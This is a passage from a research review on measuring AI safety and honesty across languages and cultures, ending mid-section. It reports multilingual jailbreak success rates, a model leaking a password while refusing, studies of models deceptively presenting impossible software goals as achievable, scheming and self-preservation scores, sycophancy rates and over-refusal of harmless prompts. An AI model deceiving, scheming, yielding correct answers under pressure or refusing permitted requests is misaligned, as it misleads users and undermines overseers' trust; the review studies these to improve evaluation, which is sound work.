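The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, using both human and machine translation. They translated only part of the set into Cantonese and Farsi. Native speakers checked the translations. Each institute then labeled the answers to the prompts in one to three languages.

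Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's answers acceptable. Every language scored above 80% for Model A and above 60% for Model B, and the non-English languages were within about 10 to 15% of English. The unsafe-response rate was probably lower than the remaining 14.9% for Model A and 26.3% for Model B, because an acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and some of the prompts were harmless.

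Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, especially outside English, and protection of intellectual property was generally strongest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. The Japanese team reports that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English.

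An overall average can hide differences within individual categories. Overall scores in French were within about 1 percentage point of those in English, but both models scored 8 to 10 points lower in French on the jailbreaking prompts and 6 to 8 points higher on private information. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in a single category.

On privacy prompts, the models surprisingly did worse in English than in other languages. Model A scored about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and Model B about 14% lower. Picking the best of several languages exaggerates the gap, because one of them will probably score well by chance. With 148 privacy prompts per language and about 85% of answers acceptable, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two languages is about 8 points if we ignore the pairing of prompts. Model A's gap could therefore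 be mostly noise.

The models also often answered in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. In the Japanese team's AILuminate test, 62% of the answers from certain models were in English. Swahili answers sometimes repeated the prompt or addressed a different question. A model could also give an acceptable answer because it misunderstood the prompt. For example, one failed to decode a French prompt and so never reached the forbidden topic.

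French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi refusals tended to avoid a direct "no", which the annotators considered impolite in those cultures. The judge often missed Farsi refusals that came later in the answer, so counting only answers that open with an apology would undercount refusals in Farsi.

Judge and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of the ten languages, with the largest differences in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In the most common type of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it. In one French test, a model declined to reveal a password but then said it wasn't "Delta012", which was the password, and the judge recorded the attack as failed.

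The Japanese team published enough numbers to calculate the judge's errors. For one model, people labeled 81 of 400 answers unacceptable and the judge caught 41, a sensitivity of 51%. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30, or 37%. It never flagged an answer that people had accepted. It counted 67 refusals by the first model, while people counted 152. In Swahili, however, the judge counted significantly more refusals than people did, so one correction for all languages would have failed.

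The Japanese annotators could see the judge's labels and the model's name, which may have influenced their own labels, and most languages had few annotators. The testers ran the test once per language, although three trial runs in English and two in Japanese gave similar results. They also put the operator's instructions and the attack into one message instead of using a separate system prompt, so the jailbreaking results may not apply to services that keep the two separate.

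Vij and colleagues still give good evidence that differences between languages are real. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in the answers rather than in how annotators judged them.

### African languages

The joint test included only one African language. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, cover ten, including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Zulu and Swahili, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. They used the language model Grok 3 to write scenarios set in the relevant countries, and then two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each scenario. Google Translate put the prompts into the local languages, and native speakers corrected them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for handling of risk and for language quality:

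| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap in risk handling is 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. These are gaps in quality scores, not unsafe-response rates. The judge is from the same OpenAI model family as the top scorer, which may have raised that model's scores. But Gemini's gap is only 5 points, so judge bias probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

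The models with poor language quality also handled risk badly. Azime and colleagues call one common failure "incidental non-assistance," in which the model fails to give harmful help only because its answer is broken or incomplete. A study that counts every unhelpful answer as safe would overestimate safety most in the languages where the model is weakest. This agrees with Dahir's results for Somali, which came from different prompts and a different judge.

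In the African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guard classifiers more often flagged harmless ones. A developer who counted only missed harmful requests would prefer the other classifiers, even if they blocked many harmless requests.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records using automatic filters and a language model. The studies mostly agree that safety training weakens in low-resource languages and when users switch languages within a prompt. Few safety benchmarks cover African languages. The review also reports that further training on a new language can weaken refusals even when all the training text is harmless, so a developer who improves a model's Swahili should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

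The review compares the 79% success rate from 2023 with rates below 15% in high-resource languages, although the 79% rate is based on up to four attempts, each in a different language, and the lower rates are based on only one.

### Harmless medical questions

These studies have examined over-refusal less, although it matters a great deal to a clinic. *HealMed* (2026) provides some evidence from harmless medical questions in nine languages, using translations reviewed by two medical experts. It counted an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. Of GPT-4o's 400 answers in each language, 1.5% were refusals in Swahili, 2.0% in Zulu and none in English. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 refused 2 of 3,600 questions across the nine languages, neither in Swahili or Zulu, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

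These rates are reassuring, although a true refusal rate of up to about 0.75% could still produce no refusals in 400 answers. The questions also came from medical datasets and were probably clearer than a worried patient's text message. Questions about overdoses that resemble harmful requests would be a harder test.

A model that rarely refuses can still give poor answers. Across ten models, a judge scored 10% of English answers, 47% of Swahili answers and 60% of Zulu answers below 3 out of 5 overall. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same in high- and low-resource languages, while the other eight models scored worse in low-resource languages.

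Developers publish their own refusal results in documents called system cards. Anthropic reports in the summary of its Claude Opus 5 card that the model has high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These are the right measures, but the clinic needs both for Swahili, along with the number of prompts used to calculate each rate.

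Refusal rates can also depend on a model's exact configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. A refusal rate measured in Swahili for one would not necessarily apply to the other.

### Do languages share one refusal mechanism?

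Researchers disagree about why refusals weaken. Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Harmful and harmless prompts produce different average hidden states, and researchers call the difference the refusal direction. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) concludes that languages covered by safety training share this direction. If so, a model that detects a harmful request in French should use much the same internal signal as in English.

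Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, question whether this extends to Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They calculated a direction for English, r(English), and another for each African language, r(language), and measured how much of the English direction the other one contains:

retained share = [r(language) · r(English)] / [r(English) · r(English)]

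The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. A share of 100% would mean that the other language contains the full English signal, 0% that it contains none, and a negative share that it points the opposite way. For Swahili in Llama, the two products are 4.73 and 17.32, so the share is 27%. These are the results for literal translations at the model's 16th layer:

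| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. Rewriting the prompts to fit the local culture changed these percentages only slightly, and the literal and local versions produced very similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical). Oppong and colleagues therefore suggest that the models represent the harmful concepts but fail to connect them to refusal.

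That last step is weaker than the measurements. The researchers calculated the literal and local directions by subtracting the same harmless prompts, and each pair of harmful prompts had the same intent, so the two directions would probably be similar even if the model understood only a few words. The weak connection to English could then reflect poor comprehension rather than a failure of safety training.

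The two findings can also both be true, because they concern different languages. A model may learn one refusal signal and use it in every language where it has had enough text and safety training, which may not include Hausa and Twi. Swahili in Llama might be an intermediate case, although its negative shares in Mistral and Qwen show that the result depends on the model as well as the language.

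The behavioral results suggest that comprehension and safety can fail separately. In Hmong, two-thirds of GPT-4's answers were unclear, so comprehension was often the problem. In Zulu, it gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts, so it often understood the request but didn't refuse. In a language like Swahili, better language training might be enough to fix poor comprehension, but fixing the failure to refuse probably also requires safety training in that language.

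Measuring hidden states can't replace testing the model's answers. Oppong and colleagues measured the internal signal without relying on generated text, so a developer can't infer from a retained share of 5% how often the model will refuse. A useful next experiment would measure the retained share and the refusal rate on the same prompts in many languages, counting unclear answers separately. If the share predicted refusals even among prompts that the model clearly understood, that would be much stronger evidence that a weak connection to the English signal causes the unsafe answers.

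## Measuring honesty across languages

Refusal tests don't cover the answers that a model does give. It might tell a patient the wrong dose, or give the right dose and then change it when the patient objects. Developers use the word "honesty" for at least four behaviors, and a model can do well on one and badly on another:

| Behavior | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Giving true answers | The share of answers that are correct |
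| Stating confidence accurately | Whether answers with a stated confidence of 90% are correct 90% of the time |
| Keeping a correct answer under pressure | How often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, which researchers call sycophancy |
| Not lying | How often the model asserts something that its other answers or its written reasoning indicate is false |

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, show why lying needs to be tested separately from accuracy. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then give the model a reason to say something else, for example in a press statement. If the statement contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie, even if the belief was wrong. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often.

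### Separating honesty from knowledge

A model that knows less in one language can look less honest in that language. Suppose a developer asks the same 100 questions in English and Swahili, then objects to every answer. In English, the model gets 80 right, then changes 16 of those and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. In Swahili, it gets 50 right, then changes 10 of those and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. It has changed 28% of its English answers and 40% of its Swahili ones, so it looks more sycophantic in Swahili. But it changed 20% of its correct answers in both languages, and changing a wrong answer after an objection may be an improvement.

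The developer should therefore count only the questions that the model first answers correctly. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses. If a model can reliably answer 40 of 100 questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, it will get about 15 more right by chance, and it may abandon those answers easily. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, removes most of the guesses.

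The questions a model answers correctly in Swahili will probably be easier than the ones it answers correctly in English, so the fairest comparison uses only the questions it answers correctly in both languages.

### True answers and invented facts

TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as the belief that cutting an earthworm in half makes two earthworms. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate it into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. People rated 100 answers per language from each of four models. Gemma 2 27B gave truthful answers 73% of the time in English and 62% in Basque, while Llama 3 8B fell from 67% to 34%. Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are smaller than expected, which is fair for Spanish but not for Llama's 33-point drop in Basque.

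TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so uninformative answers can inflate a model's score. A version of Llama 3 70B without chat training scored 58% in Spanish and 36% in English, but 33% of its Spanish answers were uninformative, compared with 2% in English. If the raters counted all the uninformative answers as truthful, about 37% of the informative answers were true in Spanish and 35% in English, so the Spanish advantage nearly disappears.

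*KatotohananQA* (2025), a Filipino version of the test, mentions another version in six African languages, including Swahili. A clinic could start with that version but would need to add local misconceptions about medicine, because many of the original questions are about the United States.

Researchers disagree about whether models invent more facts in languages with less text. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question, and used a classifier to find words in the answer that the passage didn't support. For the two largest models, 1% and 3% of English answers contained such words, compared with 18% and 19% of Icelandic ones. They warn that the classifier may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages.

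*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested models on open-ended questions in 30 languages. The rate of invented content, adjusted for answer length, seemed unrelated to how much text a language has online. The study used a detector to flag invented content and corrected the rates for the detector's errors in each language. For example, if a detector flags 10% of words, 60% of its flags are right and it finds half of all invented words, the true rate is 10% × 0.6 / 0.5 = 12%. For 25 of the languages, the detector's accuracy was estimated only from errors that GPT-4 had inserted. In the other five, which also had human labels, the detector did clearly worse on those labels than on the inserted errors. The two studies also set different tasks, so they don't settle the question for a language like Swahili.

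### Stated confidence is a prediction

When a model says that it is 90% sure, it is predicting the probability that its answer is correct. The clinical measures of calibration therefore apply directly, with a correct answer as the event. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in each language and says it is 90% sure every time. It gets 180 right in English and 140 in Swahili:

English: O/E = 180/180 = 1.00

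Swahili: O/E = 140/180 = 0.78

A Swahili speaker who trusts the model's stated confidence of 90% would expect one wrong answer in ten but get three. The model would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 70% instead, even with its lower accuracy in Swahili.

A calibration curve shows whether the problem affects all levels of confidence. To draw one for each language:

1. Ask the same questions in each language, with the instructions in that language too, and require an answer and a percentage. Count the replies that lack either.
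2. Mark each answer right or wrong, using a judge or answer key that people have checked in that language.
3. Plot the stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. A curve below the diagonal means overconfidence.
4. Show how many answers lie behind each part of the curve, and add confidence intervals.
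5. Report the O/E ratio and the calibration slope for each language.

The rule of 200 events and 200 non-events requires at least 200 wrong answers, which takes about 670 questions at 70% accuracy and 2,000 at 90%.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, show why the fourth step matters. When they grouped answers into ten equal confidence ranges, the German, Hindi and Chinese curves were jagged and U-shaped, mostly because few answers had low confidence. Smoothed curves were much more stable.

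One study tested 23 open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. It measured confidence in several ways, including the model's internal probability for its chosen option, agreement among ten repeated answers, phrases such as "possibly", and stated percentages. Overall, calibration was best in English, though its lead over French could be due to chance. Calibration still varied by language after adjustment for accuracy. Stated percentages had the worst calibration, but only 10 of their 84 comparisons between languages were statistically significant, compared with 42 for phrases. The evidence that calibration depends on language is therefore weaker for percentages than for phrases.

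Speakers of different languages also interpret expressions of confidence differently. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of probabilities each phrase suggested. Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident phrases, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident ones. A language model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Still, a clinic should ask Swahili speakers how they understand the model's phrases before relying on those phrases.

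All seven of those languages have plenty of text. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) covered over 100 languages and found a larger gap. For Llama 3, the average calibration error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. However, the paper studied confidence signals inside the model, which users don't see.

The test's set-up can also create or hide a gap. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer questions and then asked each model whether its answer was correct. For identical answers, changing only the language of the second request shifted the calibration error by up to 4 percentage points.

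The scoring method mattered even more. When Yeom and colleagues compared the chosen option with the answer key, multiple-choice accuracy was 19.8 points lower in Hindi than in English. Using an automated judge would have reduced the measured gap to 3.8 points, because the judge accepted many wrong answers. The true gap may be below 19.8 points, since reviewers found major defects, mostly in the translations, in 38 of the 144 multiple-choice items they checked.

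A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable math problems in English, French and Greek. When prompted to look for unsolvable problems, the multilingual models caught about the same share of them in each language. But they also wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English, which a developer would miss by counting only the unsolvable problems caught.

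### Giving up correct answers under pressure

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, used the control for knowledge described above. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA and 100 from a general knowledge test, GlobalMMLU, and asked three models the same questions in six languages. They then objected to each answer in four ways: saying it was incorrect, saying most people disagreed, expressing doubt, and making an emotional appeal. None of the objections suggested a different answer. The table shows how often the models abandoned answers that had been correct:

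| Model and test | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 68% | 69% | 61% | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GlobalMMLU | 63% | 40% | 51% | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
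| GPT-5.4 mini, GlobalMMLU | 25% | 14% | 23% | 22% | 27% | 30% |

Pokharel and Agrawal describe Llama as giving in often in every language, Qwen as giving in mostly in English, and GPT-5.4 mini as holding firm. The last description overstates GPT-5.4 mini's firmness, because it abandoned 39% of its correct TruthfulQA answers and 48% of its correct GlobalMMLU answers when the user simply said they were incorrect.

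Qwen's result is the most surprising, since English was also its most accurate language. A developer who assumed that honesty is always strongest in English would have been wrong about Qwen. Differences in which questions it first got right probably don't explain this. On TruthfulQA, Qwen first got 70 questions right in English and 60 in Japanese. Even if the 70 included all 60, and Qwen gave in on all of the other ten, it would still have given in on 58% of the shared questions in English, compared with 10% in Japanese.

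The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they appear to treat the four objections to each question as independent. For Qwen in English on GlobalMMLU, the margin of error is 5.5 points, but it would be 11 if the model always responded the same way to all four. The 37-point gap between English and Japanese would still be clear, but many of the smaller differences in the table would not.

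The control matters in this study because Llama changed its answer in 65% of TruthfulQA trials, but in most of those its first answer had been wrong. When models changed a wrong answer, they switched to the correct one 40% to 45% of the time. A clinic could easily try asking models to reason briefly in English before answering, which reduced the loss of correct answers by 16 to 34 points in the study.

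*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) used a looser measure, how often a model agreed with an opinion attributed to a friend. It tested three models in six languages on 353 opinions about abortion, feminism, atheism or climate change. Each prompt gave the friend's opinion and asked for the model's stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English, and Claude 3.5 Haiku with 21% and 3%. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43% in French, 11% in English and 2% in Portuguese.

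Language clearly affected these answers, but the study is weak evidence about sycophancy. Most of the opinions are neither correct nor incorrect, and a model that agrees with a friend's view may have given the same view if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A better test would present each opinion and its opposite, and count how often the model agrees with both. The models are also old, and people checked the judge's labels only in English and Arabic.

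Aldahlawi and colleagues also report that GPT-4o mini agreed in exactly one language for 33% of the opinions. Chance could produce a figure that high, since a model that agreed at random 10% of the time in each of six languages would agree in exactly one language for 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 35%, of opinions. However, 63% of GPT-4o mini's single-language agreements were in Arabic, which random variation alone would not explain.

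### Lying and deception

The evidence is thinnest for lying. One arXiv search for a version of the MASK honesty benchmark in other languages found none, and the few deception tests outside English mostly cover languages with plenty of text. Tests that check only what a model says also miss agents that say one thing and do another.

The largest of these tests, *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave seven recent models Chinese and English software tasks with impossible requirements, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects. It counted an answer as deceptive if the model recognized the problem in its written reasoning but presented the goal as achievable. If the model never noticed the problem, it recorded a capability failure. This is another way to control for knowledge, although it misses models that recognize a problem without writing it down.

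The overall deception rates were nearly equal, at 57% in Chinese and 59% in English. Individual models differed more between the two languages, and Qwen3.7-Max was deceptive 13 percentage points more often in English. People agreed with 94 of the 100 judge labels they checked, but that sample is too small to show whether the judge was equally accurate in both languages.

Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, used one model to probe Qwen3-30B-A3B in long conversations and another to score it from 1 to 10 on five kinds of scheming. They report scores 34% higher in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese than in English and Chinese. The difference is only 0.7 points, and about half of it comes from self-preservation. The English and Spanish scores for deceiving the user were identical. The study tested only one model and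 used one judge, so it is a reason to test further but doesn't establish a general pattern.

Researchers have also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to look for lies. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe only on English lies, and it detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a c-statistic of 1.00. But the lies were all about capital cities, and the model was very small. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested only English and calls transfer to other languages an open question.

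The clinic could adapt the MASK method. It would ask the model about a medicine three times in Swahili, keep only the facts all three answers agree on, and then have a worried relative ask the model to tell the patient something more comforting.

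## Measuring harmlessness across cultures

Language can affect a model's answers, but culture can also affect which answers count as harmful. In some places, families expect a doctor to soften or withhold a terminal diagnosis, while patients elsewhere would consider that a serious wrong. If a model gives a dying patient a comforting half-truth, that answer could be acceptable at one site and harmful at another, even when perfectly translated. Laws matter too. Some Cantonese copyright prompts in the government joint test were no longer violations under Canadian law. Culture also varies within a language, and English speakers in London, Lagos and Delhi may disagree about whether a remark is an insult.

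### When hospitals define delirium differently

Doctors have this problem with delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in hospital patients. *Concordance between DSM-IV and DSM-5 criteria for delirium diagnosis* compared three definitions on the same 768 patients. Of these, 510 met the older DSM-IV criteria, 158 met a strict reading of the newer DSM-5 criteria, and 466 met a relaxed reading. If a model correctly predicted 510 cases under the older criteria, its observed-to-expected ratio for the same patients would be 158/510, or 0.31, under the strict reading.

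The patients and the definition of the outcome usually change together. *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* (Venturini, Schmutz Gelsomino and colleagues, 2026) tested an American model on 2,159 Swiss patients. Delirium rates were 8.1% in the development data, 13.8% in the data the Mayo Clinic later used to recalibrate the model, and 17.0% in Switzerland. Each group had a different method of diagnosis, but the Swiss patients were also older, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition. Among medical patients, the c-statistic was 0.87 for the original model and 0.78 for the recalibrated one. The recalibrated model also predicted too little delirium. Venturini and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse because of the change of definition, a smaller sample or a cruder measure of fall risk.

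Validation studies often change the outcome definition. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* found that 17 of 45 validation studies deliberately used a different outcome definition from the original model's, and another six left it unclear. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies with delirium rates from 1.4% to 28.4% and concluded that their methods of diagnosis identify "overlapping but not identical clinical events".

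### Global, local and mixed definitions

A single global definition of harm makes rates comparable and needs only one guideline, but it can miss harms that its writers don't recognize. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, estimated how often this happens. They sorted raters into four groups by how traditional or secular their countries are, and by whether people there put more weight on survival or on self-expression. In most of the datasets they examined, 10% to 14% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one group, and would have been labeled safe if that group had been left out.

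Some of those items were probably flagged by chance. Suppose two groups have identical views, and half of the people in each find a post unsafe. With three raters per group, the method would still flag the post as culturally sensitive 22% of the time. Under a stricter threshold, the share of items flagged fell to about 3%.

Local definitions of harm fit the users and their laws better, and give the people affected a say. But every site then needs its own guideline, raters and validated judge, and a 3% rate no longer means the same thing in different countries. A dataset in a local language may also not reflect what its speakers consider harmful. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) rightly criticize the assumption that categories of harm transfer unchanged between cultures, but they kept the source datasets' labels and machine-translated their culture-specific material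 from Hindi into languages such as Tamil. The Tamil labels therefore don't show what Tamil speakers consider harmful.

The third option is a common core with local additions. *Schützen* (2026) does this for Bulgaria and Germany by rewriting general questions around local people and events, then adding questions about each country's sensitive topics. For each country it covers, *XL-SafetyBench* scores models separately on 450 attack prompts about local forms of harm and on 100 ordinary tasks with a cultural sensitivity hidden in the details.

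A core with local additions requires someone to decide what belongs in the core. For *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 975 universal norms, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 specific ones from 49 countries, such as not standing chopsticks upright in rice. They kept a norm only if at least two of three annotators confirmed its category, and discarded about a quarter of the candidates. People writing a real guideline can't discard the difficult cases so easily. Even so, this option is probably the best default, because it allows comparisons between sites without ignoring local harms.

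### The censorship objection

Judging harm by local standards can build in censorship or discrimination. A government may want criticism of its leaders labeled harmful, and a majority may see nothing wrong with abuse of a minority. One item in Saakyan and colleagues' data is a post praising Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries that emphasize self-expression called it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular countries that emphasize survival. A purely local standard based on the second group's votes would accept the post, although five raters is a very small sample.

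Defenders of local standards can rightly reply that a global standard also imposes someone's values, often those of an American company, but that doesn't help a gay user in a hostile country. A better approach is to set a global core and limit what local raters can change. The core would list answers that are harmful everywhere and harmless requests that a model should answer everywhere, such as where to get an HIV test. Local raters could add harms but not remove anything from either list. They would also label "illegal here" separately from "harmful", so a censorship law would not change the measured rate of harm. A developer can measure a model against a local standard without agreeing to enforce it.

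These limits rest on a moral commitment. Liang and colleagues base their universal norms partly on human-rights documents, and they acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions contest this. A government that rejects some of these norms will still see them as foreign, but Liang and colleagues have at least written down the choice it disputes.

Models may also too often treat universal protections as local customs. Liang and colleagues gave 21 models statements that misdescribed whom a norm applies to. The models accepted the statement or gave other wrong guidance 44% to 87% of the time when it presented a universal norm as specific to one culture, but only 2% to 17% of the time when it presented a local custom as universal. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the models had to judge whether each statement was culturally accurate, and a statement that a particular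 country forbids torture can be accurate even though the norm is universal. The test was also entirely in English.

### Who should label the answers

Most of the raters should come from the site's own population. Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural background helped predict safety ratings in six of eight datasets, even after they accounted for the available data on age, gender and ethnicity. But it explained only about 5% of the remaining differences between raters, so people from the same culture still disagree a lot, and a single rater can't represent a whole country.

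Ratings also depend on whether raters belong to the group that an answer is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content aimed at Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' ratings by assuming they are always too lenient.

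Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting people by the country where they were born or have lived longest, or by a smaller region if possible. A clinic in Mombasa would need to recruit local patients of different ages and religions, and clinicians to check the medical facts. Swahili speakers who grew up in London would be a poor substitute for the local patients.

The guideline should also specify who might be harmed. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters how harmful an image was to them and how harmful other people would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Demographic groups' average ratings ranged from 0.77 to 1.20 for harm to the rater and from 1.15 to 1.36 for harm to others.

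Language models are not yet good substitutes for these raters. Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict each cultural group's judgments. On the one dataset that covered all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labels everything unsafe. Models trained to find culturally sensitive items, so that people could label those first, did a little better. The best had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for flagging everything. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found.

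### How many raters, and how to keep their disagreement

The number of raters needed depends on how divided people are. If 90% of patients would call an answer harmful, the majority of three random raters will agree with them 97% of the time. If only 70% would, the majority will agree with them 78% of the time with three raters, 84% with five and 92% with 11. A developer could start with three raters per answer and add more when those three disagree.

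Adding more raters does not remove disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item and an agreement score of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. The extra ratings are still useful because they show how opinions are split.

Keeping the individual votes also matters for comparing sites. Suppose that at one site, 30% of raters object to each of 100 answers. At another, every rater objects to the same 30 answers and nobody objects to the rest. The average share of "harmful" votes is 30% at both sites, but a majority vote would label none of the answers harmful at the first site and 30% of them harmful at the second. A developer that can't publish every vote should at least report the share of "harmful" votes for each answer and each group of raters.

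To separate cultural differences from differences between individuals, Saakyan and colleagues recommend a multilevel model. For yes-or-no labels, it looks like this:

log-odds(rater i calls answer j harmful) = β0 + βgroup + ui + vj

Here βgroup is the average difference for the rater's cultural group, ui is how strict the individual rater is, and vj is how harmful the answer seems to raters in general. Fitting the model requires raters who each label many answers, and answers labeled by people from several groups. This form assumes that a group is equally strict about every topic. If a group is strict about religion but lenient about politics, the model needs a separate term for each combination of group and topic.

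### IndicSafe

*IndicSafe* tests models on local topics using a single definition of harm. Researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts in English, 125 of them harmless, about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers translated all 500 into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Ten models answered the resulting 6,000 prompts, and GPT-4o labeled 50.5% of the answers safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous.

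Individual models varied widely around these averages. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-4o Mini and 50% for Qwen 1.5. Over-refusal was worst in Mistral 7B v0.2, an older model that refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi (77 of 125) and 30.4% in Bengali. Llama 4, a newer model, refused 23.2% in Telugu.

The study's best-known finding is that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. Requiring every label to match is a very strict test. If each of 12 answers independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only about 12% of the time. Errors by the judge and random variation in the answers could therefore explain part of the disagreement.

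Caste and politics were among the hardest subjects. The prompts with the most varied labels included requests to explain why only one caste is intelligent and to spread rumors about rigged elections in Uttar Pradesh. The judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.61 for political manipulation and for caste and gender discrimination, compared with 0.71 for harmful instructions. *IndicSafe* reports that a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes was labeled unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi, and interprets this as a way around safety controls. But the judge labeled the model's answers, so a safe label in Odia could mean that the model gave a better answer in that language.

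The judge was also instructed to count factually incorrect answers as unsafe, which raises the unsafe-response rate of any model that often gets facts wrong. Because the instructions were the same for every language, the study can't show whether Tamil and Punjabi speakers would disagree about which answers are unsafe.

### UbuntuGuard

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether guard classifiers can apply rules written for a particular country. It started with questions from 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in the expert's country. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations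 into ten languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu.

The table shows F1 scores for detecting broken rules, multiplied by 100, for six of the 15 models:

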